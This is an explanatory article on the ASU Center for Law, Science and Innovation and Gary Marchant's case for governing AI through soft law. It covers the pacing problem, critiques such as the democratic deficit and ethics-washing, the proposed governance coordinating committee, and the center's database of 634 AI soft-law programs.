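# The ASU Center for Law, Science and Innovation and the Soft-Law Governance of AI

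## The center and the problem of law falling behind technology

The Center for Law, Science and Innovation is a research and teaching center at Arizona State University's (ASU) Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law. Its scholars study how to govern technologies that change faster than legislatures can write rules for them. In AI policy, it is best known for its work on soft law, which consists of principles, standards and codes that set expectations for companies but that governments do not directly enforce.

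The law school launched the center in 1984 as the Center for the Study of Law, Science, and Technology. The university describes it as the first center of its kind in the country, and ASU News' *ASU law center commemorates 25th anniversary* also calls it the largest. In its early years, the center mostly gave the school's scientifically trained professors a place to talk and write about law and science. The school named Gary Marchant executive director in 2001 to widen the center's range. In January 2010, it gave the center its present name, intending it to play a larger role in national policy debates.

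Marchant's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate in genetics in 1986 and a Harvard law degree in 1990, followed by nine years at the firm Kirkland & Ellis in Washington, where he represented clients before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Food and Drug Administration and other regulators. He therefore knew agency rulemaking as a lawyer who had to work to its timetable. He came to AI late. Around 2014 a student asked him to supervise a syllabus for a course on AI law, and he agreed reluctantly, thinking it a waste of time. Five years later he went looking for the syllabus because he was about to teach the course himself.

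Marchant is now the center's faculty director. Daniel Drane III is executive director, and Sean Harrington runs a studio for AI and legal technology. The law school offers its students more than 50 courses in the field and a certificate, according to ASU Law's *Center for Law, Science and Innovation*. Since 2013, Marchant has organized a conference series on the governance of emerging technologies, which held its eleventh meeting in 2024.

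The center "does not take positions on policy issues", according to a disclaimer on its blog, which also carries its *Workshop on the Governance of AI through Soft Law* (2020). The arguments for soft law are therefore those of Marchant and his co-authors. Still, the center's stated mission is to use law "to enable innovation", and the Charles Koch Foundation, a philanthropy known for backing market-oriented scholarship, paid for the 2020 workshop. Neither fact determines whether the arguments are right, but both are relevant because the arguments favor voluntary rules.

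The center's journal, *Jurimetrics*, is 25 years older than the center. Layman Allen started it in 1959 as *Modern Uses of Logic in Law* (*MULL*), and it took its present name in 1966. The library record for the American Bar Association's *MULL* (1959) lists the association's committee on electronic data retrieval, working from New Haven, as publisher and Yale Law School as a second corporate author. Today the quarterly belongs jointly to the center and the association's Science & Technology Law Section, and its circulation is above 8,000, according to ASU Law's *Jurimetrics Journal*. Students edit it, but it also uses peer review, which few student-edited law journals do. It published a special issue on soft law in 2020.

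### Hard law and soft law

*Hard law* is legislation and regulation that a government can enforce directly. For AI, the clearest example is the European Union's AI Act, which the Institute for Law & AI describes as the first comprehensive legal framework designed specifically for the technology. The Act's first prohibitions took effect on February 2, 2025, including bans on social scoring by governments and on manipulative systems aimed at vulnerable people. Penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, according to *The AI Republic*, a commentary by the law firm Foley & Lardner. Chisholm (2026) noted in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* that by October 2026 the EU was delaying parts of the Act.

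In ASU News' *Exploring the intersection of law and technology* (2024), Marchant defined *soft law* as any measure that sets "substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable by government". He includes private standards, codes of conduct, best practices, voluntary agreements and ethical principles. A recent American example is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order says developers may submit unreleased frontier models (the most capable systems) for federal risk assessment up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, and it forbids mandatory licensing. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), calls the order "a textbook example of soft law".

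That label fits only part of the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the president also directed federal agencies to harden the government's own infrastructure against AI-enabled risks, and agencies have to follow such directions. The soft part is the request to companies, which can decline without a legal penalty. The order also shows that a government can write soft law, though people often equate soft law with an industry writing its own rules. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant likewise argued that self-regulation can be part of soft law but is "far from the whole story".

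### The pacing problem

Marchant's argument for accepting rules that nobody can directly enforce starts from what he calls the pacing problem. His shortest version, given to ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), is that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation".

The longer version came out of the Pacing Project, a research program at ASU that Marchant ran with his colleagues Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. The university's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics paid for its first years, and the National Science Foundation later added a grant. Its main product was their 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant's chapter, "The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law", argues that technology is speeding up while legal institutions are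 slowing down. If both are true, the gap widens even when no legislator or regulator does anything wrong.

To show how quickly technology was advancing, Marchant collected growth rates. The GenBank database grew from 606 DNA sequences in 1982 to more than 108 million in 2009, doubling about every year and a half. The cost of sequencing fell 100,000-fold in a decade. Scientific citations on nanotechnology rose from about 400 in 1990 to more than 10,000 in 2002. He attributed this growth to a growing workforce (the number of American engineers had doubled about every ten years) and to the merging of separate fields. For example, manufacturers had begun adding drugs to medical devices such as pacemaker electrodes.

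Most of the figures count output, such as papers and sequences, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a technology reaches people and raises a legal question. Marchant's broadest measure, patent applications worldwide, grew by only 4.7% a year between 1995 and 2005, a rate that doubles the total in about 15 years. The acceleration is therefore much clearer in particular fields than in technology as a whole.

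The second half, on law, is the stronger one. Marchant distinguishes two faults, one of which is that legislators write statutes as if circumstances won't change. His classic example is the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, in which Congress set increasingly strict duties for states with too much ozone. Congress tied those duties to the ozone standard of the day, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour, although the same statute told the EPA to review that standard every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the limit and the way of measuring it. The duties no longer made sense as written, and years of litigation and piecemeal fixes followed.

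The other fault is that the institutions themselves have become slower, each for its own reasons:

- **Legislatures** can take up only a few issues in a session, and often need a crisis or a headline to act at all. Once they have acted, they may not return for decades. Marchant noted that every US environmental statute had passed its date for reauthorization.
- **Agencies** must produce more and more analysis to satisfy Congress and survive review in court. Administrative lawyers call the result "ossification": new rules take longer, old ones go without revision, and some agencies all but give up on rulemaking. Marchant conceded that scholars dispute how far this has gone and what causes it.
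- **Courts** follow precedent by design, and a single case can take years. In the Microsoft antitrust litigation a federal appeals court found itself judging conduct six years old, and remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

The Delaney Clause shows how long a mismatch between law and science can last. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, on the belief that carcinogens were rare. Later tests suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but judges repeatedly told them that only Congress could change the text, which it did in 1996.

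Marchant borrows a list from the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses of four ways the law can fall behind technology. A new technology may lack restrictions it needs, lawyers may not know how an existing rule applies to it, a rule may cover too much or too little, or the technology may make a rule obsolete. Only the first clearly calls for new law. An overbroad or obsolete rule, such as the Delaney Clause, needs to be amended or repealed, and a clear court ruling may be enough to resolve uncertainty. People can therefore agree that the law is behind and still want opposite changes.

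### From nanotechnology to AI

Marchant first worked out much of this in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter. He held federal grants on its governance from 2007, and in March 2011 he organized a workshop on soft-law oversight for it. Writing for the Carnegie Council in 2021, he recalled discussions 15 years earlier in which some participants insisted that only hard law would be adequate. He wrote that the United States still had no hard law specific to nanotechnology.

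That is a little too strong, since in 2017 the EPA did require makers of certain nanoscale materials to file one-time reports, though this was much less than the regime those participants had wanted. In the 2011 chapter, Marchant himself thought that regulating nanotechnology would "likely be premature", because nobody could yet predict its risks or agree on a definition. So the 15-year delay was partly slowness and partly a reasonable decision to wait. The pacing problem, as he describes it, includes both, and they are hard to tell apart from outside.

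With AI, even a few weeks can be considered a long delay. Executive Order 14409 limits the federal review of an unreleased model to 30 days. Liu explains for the Federation of American Scientists that the reason for the limit is that a longer review might slow American innovation. The Clean Air Act gave the EPA five years between reviews of its ozone standard. The comparison is loose, since one review covers a single product and the other a national rule, and the 30-day limit reflects a political judgment about how much delay the industry should bear.

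A statute that wrote a specific level of AI capability into law, as the Clean Air Act did with a level of ozone, would become outdated once ordinary models passed that level. Marchant went further in his 2024 interview, arguing that Congress is "institutionally incapable" of providing an effective framework for AI and should not try, because any statute would be obsolete "by the time the ink dries".

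By March 20, 2026, however, lawmakers in 44 states and the District of Columbia had introduced more than 800 AI bills that year, after more than 1,000 in 2025, according to a legislation tracker cited in the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). While Marchant worries that law falls behind technology, the foundation worries that lawmakers are acting before they understand it. Most bills never become law, so the count is a better measure of lawmakers' interest in regulating AI than of the laws they enact. Still, it suggests that the delay is mainly in Washington. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it. In November 2026 the legal scholar Rubenstein still argued in *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) for state action "unless Congress acts".

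A more basic objection comes from Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska who accepts most of the diagnosis. He cites Marchant's chapter and agrees that rulemaking is slow and rigid, but concludes in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it". Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud. General duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care, age better than rules about a named technology because they leave the details to a judge who will know the facts. Dickinson also distrusts the usual way around slow rulemaking. Agencies fall back on informal pressure and on guidance documents, which closely resemble soft law, and he thinks this makes them less transparent and less accountable.

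Marchant and Dickinson disagree less than this suggests, because Marchant also expects the courts to decide most legal questions about AI. He adds that they will need several years, and that everyone will have to live with the uncertainty until then. Dickinson's argument is strongest where AI causes a familiar harm and the victim can sue. Because a court has to wait for a dispute, the argument is weaker where the harm is new or so large that compensation is little use.

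Soft law is only one possible response to the pacing problem. In 2011 Marchant listed nine, most of which were ways to make hard law quicker or easier to revise: faster rulemaking procedures, specialized courts, statutes that expire unless the legislature renews them, and compulsory periodic reviews. Another was self-regulation under an agency's supervision. ASU News' *Professors co-edit book about lag between technology development, oversight* also mentioned that voluntary or soft-law approaches "may be necessary with many technologies". In *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem*, Marchant (2020) argued that no single tool would work and that the best available course was to combine several imperfect ones. By then he was giving most of his attention to soft law.

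## The argument for soft law and for a coordinating committee

Marchant made his main case for governing AI through soft law in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper for a series at the University of California, Los Angeles. He was answering people such as Elon Musk, who had tweeted in 2017 that AI needed regulation "like we do food, drugs, aircraft & cars". Marchant did not argue that voluntary rules are better than regulation, and called soft law a "second-best approach". His case rests on four premises:

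- Governments will not regulate AI comprehensively any time soon.
- AI's uses and risks cut across industries, agencies and borders.
- Almost anyone can start a soft-law program, anywhere, and revise it quickly.
- Outside pressure can make such programs effective enough to fill the gap for now.

### Whether regulation can keep up

Marchant based the first premise mainly on the pacing problem, but he also argued that nobody could predict AI's risks and benefits well enough to write rules in advance, and that governments competing over the technology did not want to slow their own companies. He expected governments to regulate particular uses at most, unless a disaster provoked a drastic law that fitted the problem badly.

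China is a good counterexample, described in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. China had binding rules for generative AI in force by August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A national standards committee then turned them into numerical tests. For example, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

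Chinese officials, however, do not have to bargain with an independent legislature. Hadfield and Clark add that nobody yet knows how the tests affect the quality and cost of AI systems. The premise is therefore more likely to hold for Western democracies, and above all for the US Congress, than for law in general.

The second premise is that many of AI's risks fall outside every existing agency's jurisdiction. Marchant's examples were technological unemployment, relationships between people and machines, biased algorithms, and the existential risk from a future superintelligence. Bias is a poor example, weaker than the other three, because courts and specialized regulators already decide discrimination cases. By 2023 Marchant himself reported in *Regulating Machine Learning* that federal agencies were issuing guidance, mostly to discourage discriminatory uses of algorithms.

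He also argued that soft law can apply internationally because it does not depend on one government's authority. That is true, but hard law can reach across borders too. The EU's AI Act covers any AI system a company puts on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

### Who can write soft law, and how quickly

An organization can write soft law without a rulemaking procedure or a grant of power from a legislature. Several groups can try different approaches at once, and a code can cover any concern the technology raises. In 2017, for example, AI researchers agreed on 23 principles at a single conference at Asilomar in California, organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology.

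Detailed soft law takes much longer. The IEEE, an engineering society that also writes standards, launched an AI ethics initiative in 2016. It approved work on fourteen standards, on subjects such as transparency and data privacy, and planned to finish them by the end of 2021. The EU's AI Act took about three years to go from proposal to enactment, so five years for a set of standards is not obviously faster. South Korea's government began a charter of robot ethics in 2007 and, according to Marchant, had not posted a final version online by 2019.

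The soft law produced fastest therefore tends to be the vaguest. Marchant admits that general language makes compliance hard to measure, and he thinks some vagueness is inevitable when nobody can predict how a technology will develop. But the link between speed and vagueness weakens his comparison with legislation, since a legislature can also write general principles more quickly than detailed rules.

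Principles can also multiply without adding much. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch had collected 167 sets of AI guidelines by April 2020. Hadfield and Clark point out that such documents overlap heavily and converge on five ideas: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, accountability and privacy. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, titled his 2021 article for Technology and Society's *Special Issue on Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* "Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law". The image fits this problem because organizations can keep issuing principles without making progress.

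The answer to that worry is that soft law should lead to something else. Marchant edited the special issue with Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, then a fellow at the center, and Katina Michael, an ASU professor, and the three wrote in their introduction that soft law was an "interim solution" and should not reduce the need for regulation. In a companion editorial, Gutierrez and colleagues (2021) urged organizations not to spend resources on programs that nobody intends to enforce or implement.

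Marchant likewise expects some soft law to "harden" into regulation. His 2019 example, a California measure supporting the Asilomar principles, was weak because the measure was a concurrent resolution, which does not bind any company.

### The charge of a democratic deficit

Hadfield and Clark raise a more serious objection to letting almost anyone write the rules. They circulated a first version of their article in 2019, and *Jurimetrics*, the center's journal, published it in its winter 2026 issue. They accept the pacing problem, citing Marchant, but argue that by relying on voluntary industry standards, governments leave political choices to private experts who do not answer to the public. They call this a *democratic deficit*.

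They contrast AI with steam boilers. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, so engineers could settle the details. Bias in AI is different because statisticians have several measures of fairness, and a system generally can't satisfy all of them. Choosing one therefore means choosing whose interests come first.

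ISO, the international standards organization, nevertheless published a technical report in 2021 that described ways to measure and treat bias. Most of the experts on ISO's committees work for companies that will adopt the standards. The public can't easily check the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of ISO's AI standards, under a license that barred them from sharing copies.

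Marchant concedes part of this. In *Coordinating Technology Governance* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), he and Wendell Wallach, a scholar at Yale's bioethics center, wrote that soft law lacks the protections for public participation that come with ordinary regulation. He also pointed out in his 2021 article for the Carnegie Council that governments set up more AI soft-law programs than any other kind of organization did. This only partly answers the objection, because a government agency can also issue a guideline without a vote or a public hearing.

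A better reply is that the objection also applies to much hard law. Hadfield and Clark direct it at the EU's AI Act too, because the Act leaves technical details to private standards bodies. They therefore propose a third arrangement, *regulatory markets*. A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a low rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators that could show they achieve it. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete for their business. The government would keep auditing the regulators against that outcome.

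This would return the value judgments to elected officials while leaving the methods to specialists. But a legislature would first have to create the market and require companies to use it, which is the kind of action Marchant doubts Congress can take.

### What happened with earlier technologies

Marchant's last premise is that soft law can work well enough in the meantime. To examine it, the center asked scholars to study the record of soft law in nanotechnology, the life sciences, the environment, and information and communications technology. Their case studies filled the fall 2020 special issue of *Jurimetrics*, which ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* describes as the first stage of the center's AI project. The closing article, *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020),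 examines what led organizations in these fields to adopt soft law.

Not all the results favor soft law. Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, studied three voluntary environmental programs: the ISO 14001 environmental management standard, sustainable forest certification, and the LEED standards for energy-efficient buildings. He concluded that soft law "can also be quite limited in what it actually achieves", according to Penn Law's *Prof. Coglianese assesses environmental soft law as a governance strategy* (2021). Because all three programs are major, their limited results matter more than the failure of an obscure code would.

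Thierer (2020), in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, was more favorable. He found that soft law had become the norm in the United States for domain names, online content, privacy and cybersecurity. Part of the reason is that in the late 1960s the Federal Communications Commission began separating basic telephone service, which it regulated, from computer services, which it mostly left alone. Thierer argued that people should judge soft law against the realistic alternative, "which in many cases may be no governance scheme whatsoever". That test is fair but easy to pass, and soft law's wide use does not show that it works.

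Marchant's main example of successful soft law comes from the life sciences. Top academic journals will not publish stem cell research unless researchers show that they have followed agreed standards. No government enforces the requirement, but scientists who ignore it can't publish in the journals that matter most for their careers. In his article for the Carnegie Council, Marchant attributed the success to credible indirect enforcement and to the perception that the standards were legitimate. An AI company does not face the same obstacle, since it can release a product without publishing a paper.

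Soft law worked less well for nanotechnology. By 2015 the field had more than a dozen significant soft-law programs, including a risk framework from the chemical company DuPont and the Environmental Defense Fund, and a European code of conduct for researchers. Federal agencies, universities, think tanks and standards bodies were holding meetings on the same questions. Marchant and Wallach concluded that these efforts lacked the coordination that might have let them "make a real difference". In *International harmonization of nanotechnology governance* (2013), Marchant and Kenneth Abbott had already judged the effects of the international programs "inconsistent and limited".

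The International Council on Nanotechnology (ICON) tried to bring the field together. It ran meetings for companies, scientists and advocacy groups, built a database of studies on the risks, and started a wiki of best practices for handling nanomaterials. Its main income was a $50,000 annual fee from each industry member. Some advocacy groups were reluctant to join because of this industry funding, and by 2015 ICON was no longer active.

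AI may be harder to govern with soft law than either field. Voluntary guidelines work best when every company gains by following them, for example because its products then work with everyone else's. Marchant acknowledged to the Carnegie Council that companies may instead have to give up profits to follow AI guidelines, such as profits from systems that manipulate people. He added that AI's opacity makes transparency harder, and that outsiders who don't understand the technology can't easily help write the rules.

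### The charge of ethics-washing

Thierer's comparison with no governance at all assumes that a weak program does no harm. Critics of *ethics-washing* argue that companies adopt principles to look responsible and to persuade lawmakers that no law is necessary, and that a voluntary program can therefore be worse than nothing. *Against AI Half Measures*, an essay on US policy, calls AI ethics "a poor substitute for laws" and urges lawmakers to draw "substantive lines".

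Marchant concedes that this happens and calls it "whitewashing." He also accepts that the "good guys" comply while the "bad guys" do not, and that soft law reassures the public less than regulation does. He proposes indirect enforcement by insurers, funders, business partners and others. But he and Gutierrez found that about two-thirds of the AI programs they studied had no public mechanism for enforcing their commitments. Indirect enforcement also leaves part of the charge unanswered, because even a well-enforced code could delay a stronger law.

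### The 2021 prediction and the EU AI Act

In 2021 Gutierrez and Marchant predicted that soft law would be the dominant form of AI governance "for the foreseeable future". The European Commission proposed the AI Act that April, and the EU enacted it in 2024, so the forecast held in Europe for about three years. It has held up better in the United States, where Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law and the president, in his June 2026 order on frontier models, asked companies to cooperate voluntarily. Some states, however, have passed binding laws.

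The AI Act still depends heavily on private rules. Hadfield and Clark explain that the Commission can ask European standards bodies to turn the Act's requirements into technical standards. If a company follows these standards, regulators will presume it complies with the law. The work began in May 2023 and is projected to finish in 2026. In the meantime, companies can rely on an approved code of practice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the first to sign the 2025 code for general-purpose models. Most providers of high-risk systems can also certify their own compliance.

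These standards and codes remain voluntary, but a company that ignores the standards has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's binding requirements, and it can face large fines if it fails. Marchant had hoped for this kind of outside pressure, though here it comes from a statute.

The Act also grew out of earlier voluntary principles. In April 2018, the Commission declined to propose new AI regulation and promised guidelines instead, though it said it would review the law if necessary. Its expert group published ethics guidelines in 2019, and the Act's preamble refers to their seven principles. Several, including human oversight, transparency and technical robustness, reappear in the Act as binding duties for high-risk systems. The European experience therefore supports Marchant's view that soft law can prepare the way for regulation, but it counts against his prediction that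 soft law would remain dominant.

### The governance coordinating committee

Another problem with soft law, in Marchant's view, is that there is too much of it. A company can't easily tell which codes overlap, which contradict one another, and what none of them covers. He and Wallach wrote about "governing the governance" of new technologies in 2013, and their 2015 article proposed a *governance coordinating committee* (GCC) for each major technology. They compared it to an orchestra conductor, who coordinates the players without playing an instrument.

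A GCC would have a staff and a widely respected leader, perhaps someone retired from industry, government, the military or academia. Marchant and Wallach also suggested a steering committee of officials, companies, advocacy groups, scientists, social scientists and concerned citizens. A GCC would work openly with the interested parties and would not require them to agree. Hundreds of organizations might take part in its discussions. The National Research Council, by contrast, appoints 12 to 20 experts with no direct stake in an issue, who meet partly in private and write a consensus report.

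The GCC's first task would be to collect the existing laws, codes and proposals for its technology. It would then look for gaps and contradictions and bring people together to address them. The 2015 article uses drones as an example. If federal aviation rules did not cover surveillance by drones, the GCC would point this out and work with industry, legislatures and advocacy groups on how to manage and pay for oversight. It would have to look for a soft-law solution first, and turn to legislation only if voluntary measures were impossible or insufficient. In a later version, the GCC would also score programs on how well they met their own goals.

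The GCC could not issue binding rules or take over an agency's authority. It would not produce new data, though it might commission reviews of existing studies. Its influence would depend on whether others found it useful and trustworthy. Marchant and Wallach thought that companies would welcome early signals about which products the public would accept, and that legislators would take the committee's proposals more seriously because the committee would already have tried the alternatives.

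It could also bargain with an industry by warning that the alternative to voluntary rules was a more bureaucratic law. Marchant similarly thinks guidelines could work for self-driving cars because companies want to avoid formal regulation. But the warning works only if companies believe a law might follow, and those that share Marchant's low opinion of Congress would have little reason to believe that.

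The instruction to prefer soft law could also make it harder for every side to see the GCC as an honest broker, as Marchant and Wallach wanted. An advocacy group that favors legislation could reasonably object that the committee had taken a position before its first meeting.

They did not settle who would fund the committee. Congress or a private foundation could pay, or government and industry could share the cost, as the Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers do for the Health Effects Institute, a research body. After ICON's experience, they advised against relying on industry money alone unless neutral experts controlled how it was spent. They also admitted that a new body would find it hard to acquire influence, authority or credibility, because each depends on the others. Some readers, they acknowledged, would find the idea "hopelessly naive".

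### From a national committee to the United Nations

The original proposal was for the United States. In *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, Wallach and Marchant (2018) called for a global committee for AI and robotics, and for national and regional ones alongside it. They argued that some questions, such as whether to restrict lethal autonomous weapons, need an international answer. They also noted that no existing institution could represent everyone with a stake in AI. North American and European companies and researchers dominated the discussion, while Africa, the Arab world and Latin America had little say.

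This is a good argument for a central body, but such a body would have to win over existing institutions. Wallach and Marchant expected these institutions to stay away if they thought a new committee would take their ideas and authority. The 2015 article had also warned that several coordinators for one technology would defeat the purpose of a single hub, which is a risk for any new body in a field with many organizations.

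As a first step, they proposed a Global Congress in a relatively neutral country. It would write preliminary guidelines for algorithms whose workings nobody can fully explain, including what testing they need and where they should not be used. Wallach later planned an International Congress for the Governance of AI in Prague for 2020, but the pandemic forced the organizers to postpone it. He also co-wrote a proposal for a coordinating committee under the G20, the group of major economies. In June and July 2023, the Carnegie Council and the IEEE's standards association held three expert workshops to break the broad functions of soft law into specific international tasks, according to the Carnegie Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance*.

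In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies that would do some of the work proposed for a GCC. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, assesses evidence about the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments and other interested groups a regular forum. Neither body can make binding rules, which would also be true of a GCC, but both start with a mandate from governments. That mandate gives them a legitimacy that Marchant and Wallach's committee would have had to earn.

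Their tasks are narrower than those proposed for a GCC. The panel reviews the science, whereas a GCC would also compare and score rules and codes, and bring companies and critics together to negotiate new ones where it found a gap. The General Assembly also limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI, which excludes the autonomous weapons that Wallach and Marchant had used to show why an international body was necessary.

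## The database of 634 AI soft-law programs

In 2021 Marchant and Gutierrez released a public database of 634 AI soft-law programs that governments, companies and other organizations issued between 2001 and 2019. A program here means a single instrument, such as a set of principles, a technical standard or a certification scheme. A GCC was meant to start with this kind of collection, though it would have covered more than soft law.

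### The project and its funding

The database was the middle part of a project on soft law's past, present and future. The project began with the *Jurimetrics* case studies. For the last part, the center asked scholars and practitioners how to make soft law more credible and effective.

These people met at two workshops. On January 9 or 10, 2020 (the organizers' accounts differ), 30 participants from universities, companies and nonprofits gathered in ASU's Washington office, where the center presented its plan for the database. The second workshop, planned for that May, took place online on October 9, and participants presented draft articles. After peer review, Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) edited a selection of the articles for the special issue, which ran across two IEEE journals in December 2021.

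The Charles Koch Foundation gave $460,000 for the work from September 2019 to June 2022, according to Arizona State University's *Advancing Soft Law Governance for Artificial Intelligence*. It gave another $430,000 for a follow-up from January 2023 to August 2024, listed in the university's records as *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence Phase 2*. Part of the money went to law students, who did research, gathered data and analyzed it. One article in the special issue carried a statement that the foundation had no role in designing the study, collecting or analyzing data, preparing the manuscript or deciding to publish it.

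The issue also included an article by Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley of the Charles Koch Institute, a sister organization of the foundation. They proposed hard law for the government's use of facial recognition, to protect civil liberties, and soft law for commercial uses, which change constantly. Their preference for soft law in business fits the foundation's market-oriented outlook.

The funding probably matters more for the choice of question than for the counts. ASU News described the project as a study of soft law as an alternative to traditional regulation, which it said can hinder innovation and quickly become outdated. That description assumes part of what the research could have tested. The counts are easier to check because the database is public. Some are also awkward for supporters of soft law, such as the large share of programs with no public means of enforcement.

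### How the team built the database

The team carried out a *scoping review*, a broad search that maps what exists on a subject without grading its quality. To qualify, a program had to:

- fit the definition of soft law;
- address the governance or management of an AI method or application;
- have a publication date no later than December 31, 2019.

The researchers recorded 14 variables for each program, including its type, its origin and the kind of organization behind it. They also labeled the text with 15 themes and 78 sub-themes. Some descriptions of the database mention 107 variables and themes, a total that includes the sub-themes. The work took about a year and a half, according to the Center for Law, Science and Innovation.

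The team explained its coding in *Soft law 2.0*, a summary for the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries. It used the OECD's 2019 AI Principles as the example. The researchers classified the OECD as a multilateral government body and the principles as international in origin. The principles contained text on 10 of the 15 themes and 18 of the 78 sub-themes. The researchers coded them as having both internal and external influence because the OECD wrote them to influence how others develop and use AI.

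The database classifies Google's AI principles and Deutsche Telekom's guidelines as internal only. Google's principles guide its employees and let the public know what to expect from the company, but Google did not publish them to direct anyone else. Of the programs in the database, 82% were meant to influence outsiders as well as the organization itself, and 18% were internal only.

These codes record what an organization set out to do, regardless of how much influence its program had. Google's principles would have the same code even if other companies had copied them, and a program written for the whole world would keep its code even if it had influenced nobody.

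### Types, dates and themes

More than half of the programs are recommendations or strategies, and another quarter are principles:

| Type of program | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and strategies | 344 | 54.3% |
| Principles | 158 | 24.9% |
| Standards | 60 | 9.5% |
| Professional guidelines and codes of conduct | 23 | 3.6% |
| Partnerships | 21 | 3.3% |
| Certification and voluntary programs | 16 | 2.5% |
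| Voluntary moratoriums and bans | 12 | 1.9% |

Standards, codes of conduct and certification schemes usually specify more precisely what a company should do, but they make up only about 16% of the programs. This mix supports the complaint that AI soft law has produced many general statements and much less that anyone could check.

Almost all of the programs were recent when the team counted them. The earliest dates from 2001, and only 20 date from 2014 or earlier. *How soft law is used in AI governance*, the Brookings post by Gutierrez and Marchant that launched the database, puts about 90% of the programs in 2017–2019. *Soft law 2.0* puts more than 94% in 2015–2019. The figures are compatible, since the longer period adds two years with relatively few programs. In a July 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, Gutierrez said about 90% were from 2016–2019, which looks like a loose recollection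 of the published numbers.

Education and the displacement of workers was the theme with the most excerpts (815), but a single long national strategy can contribute many of them. General transparency was the sub-theme found in the most programs (43%). General mentions of discrimination and bias were also common, as was AI literacy.

### Where the programs came from and who led them

The programs came from 64 countries and regions. About 54% were from the United States, Europe or international organizations. The team found programs in only two sub-Saharan African countries, Kenya and Mauritius, and in only one South Asian country, India.

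Some of this imbalance may come from the search. Gutierrez told the Carnegie Council that the team focused mainly on English-language programs and used Google Translate for others it came across. Governments in Kenya, Mauritius and India all work partly in English. Poorer countries may well publish less on AI, but this kind of search would also miss some of what they do publish.

Governments acting alone created 36% of the programs. Alliances of governments, companies and nonprofits created another 21%, and alliances of nonprofits and companies 12%. The pattern varies a great deal by region, as the figures in *Soft law 2.0* show:

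| Who led the program | United States | Europe | International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government alone | 24% | 51% | 25% |
| Government with others | 19% | 30% | 56% |
| Companies alone | 23% | 1% | 1% |
| Nonprofits alone | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| Nonprofits with companies | 21% | 11% | 10% |

Gutierrez attributed the difference to regulatory philosophy, saying that European governments take precautions early while the United States is more hands-off. That is plausible, but the categories may exaggerate the contrast. The published percentages imply only about 70 European programs, against about 163 American ones, and the Brookings post lists the United Kingdom separately from Europe. If "Europe" mostly means bodies that act for the whole continent, such as the European Commission, government would dominate the group almost by definition, because national companies would appear under their own countries.

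The large government share surprised Gutierrez, but Marchant had seen something similar with nanotechnology. He told the Carnegie Council about an off-the-record meeting some 15 years earlier, at which every US agency present said it would have to rely on soft law in the short term. The agencies could not write regulations until they had definitions and methods of measurement, which they expected to take ten years. Self-driving cars are a later example. Gutierrez said 14 or 15 countries in the database had issued guidelines for developing, testing and launching fully autonomous vehicles, without specific national regulations on exactly what companies must do.

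### What a count cannot show

The database counts each program once, whether it is the OECD's principles or one company's guidelines. A high count therefore shows that many organizations found soft law worth writing. It can't show whether anyone complied or whether AI systems became safer or fairer as a result, which a scoping review is not designed to assess.

The count also cannot establish that soft law is the main way of governing AI. The researchers did not count hard law, so the database cannot support the Brookings post's description of soft law as "the most common form of AI governance". Even if they had counted both, comparing the totals would mislead, since one statute can affect more companies than a hundred sets of principles.

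The definition is also broad. Many of the 344 recommendations and strategies are government plans, parts of which concern industrial policy more than the responsible use of AI. For example, a French document called for public purchasing to support European industries, and a Korean one called for businesses to establish "early dominance" in intelligent technology. Such aims set expectations of a kind, but have little to do with the risks Marchant wanted soft law to cover.

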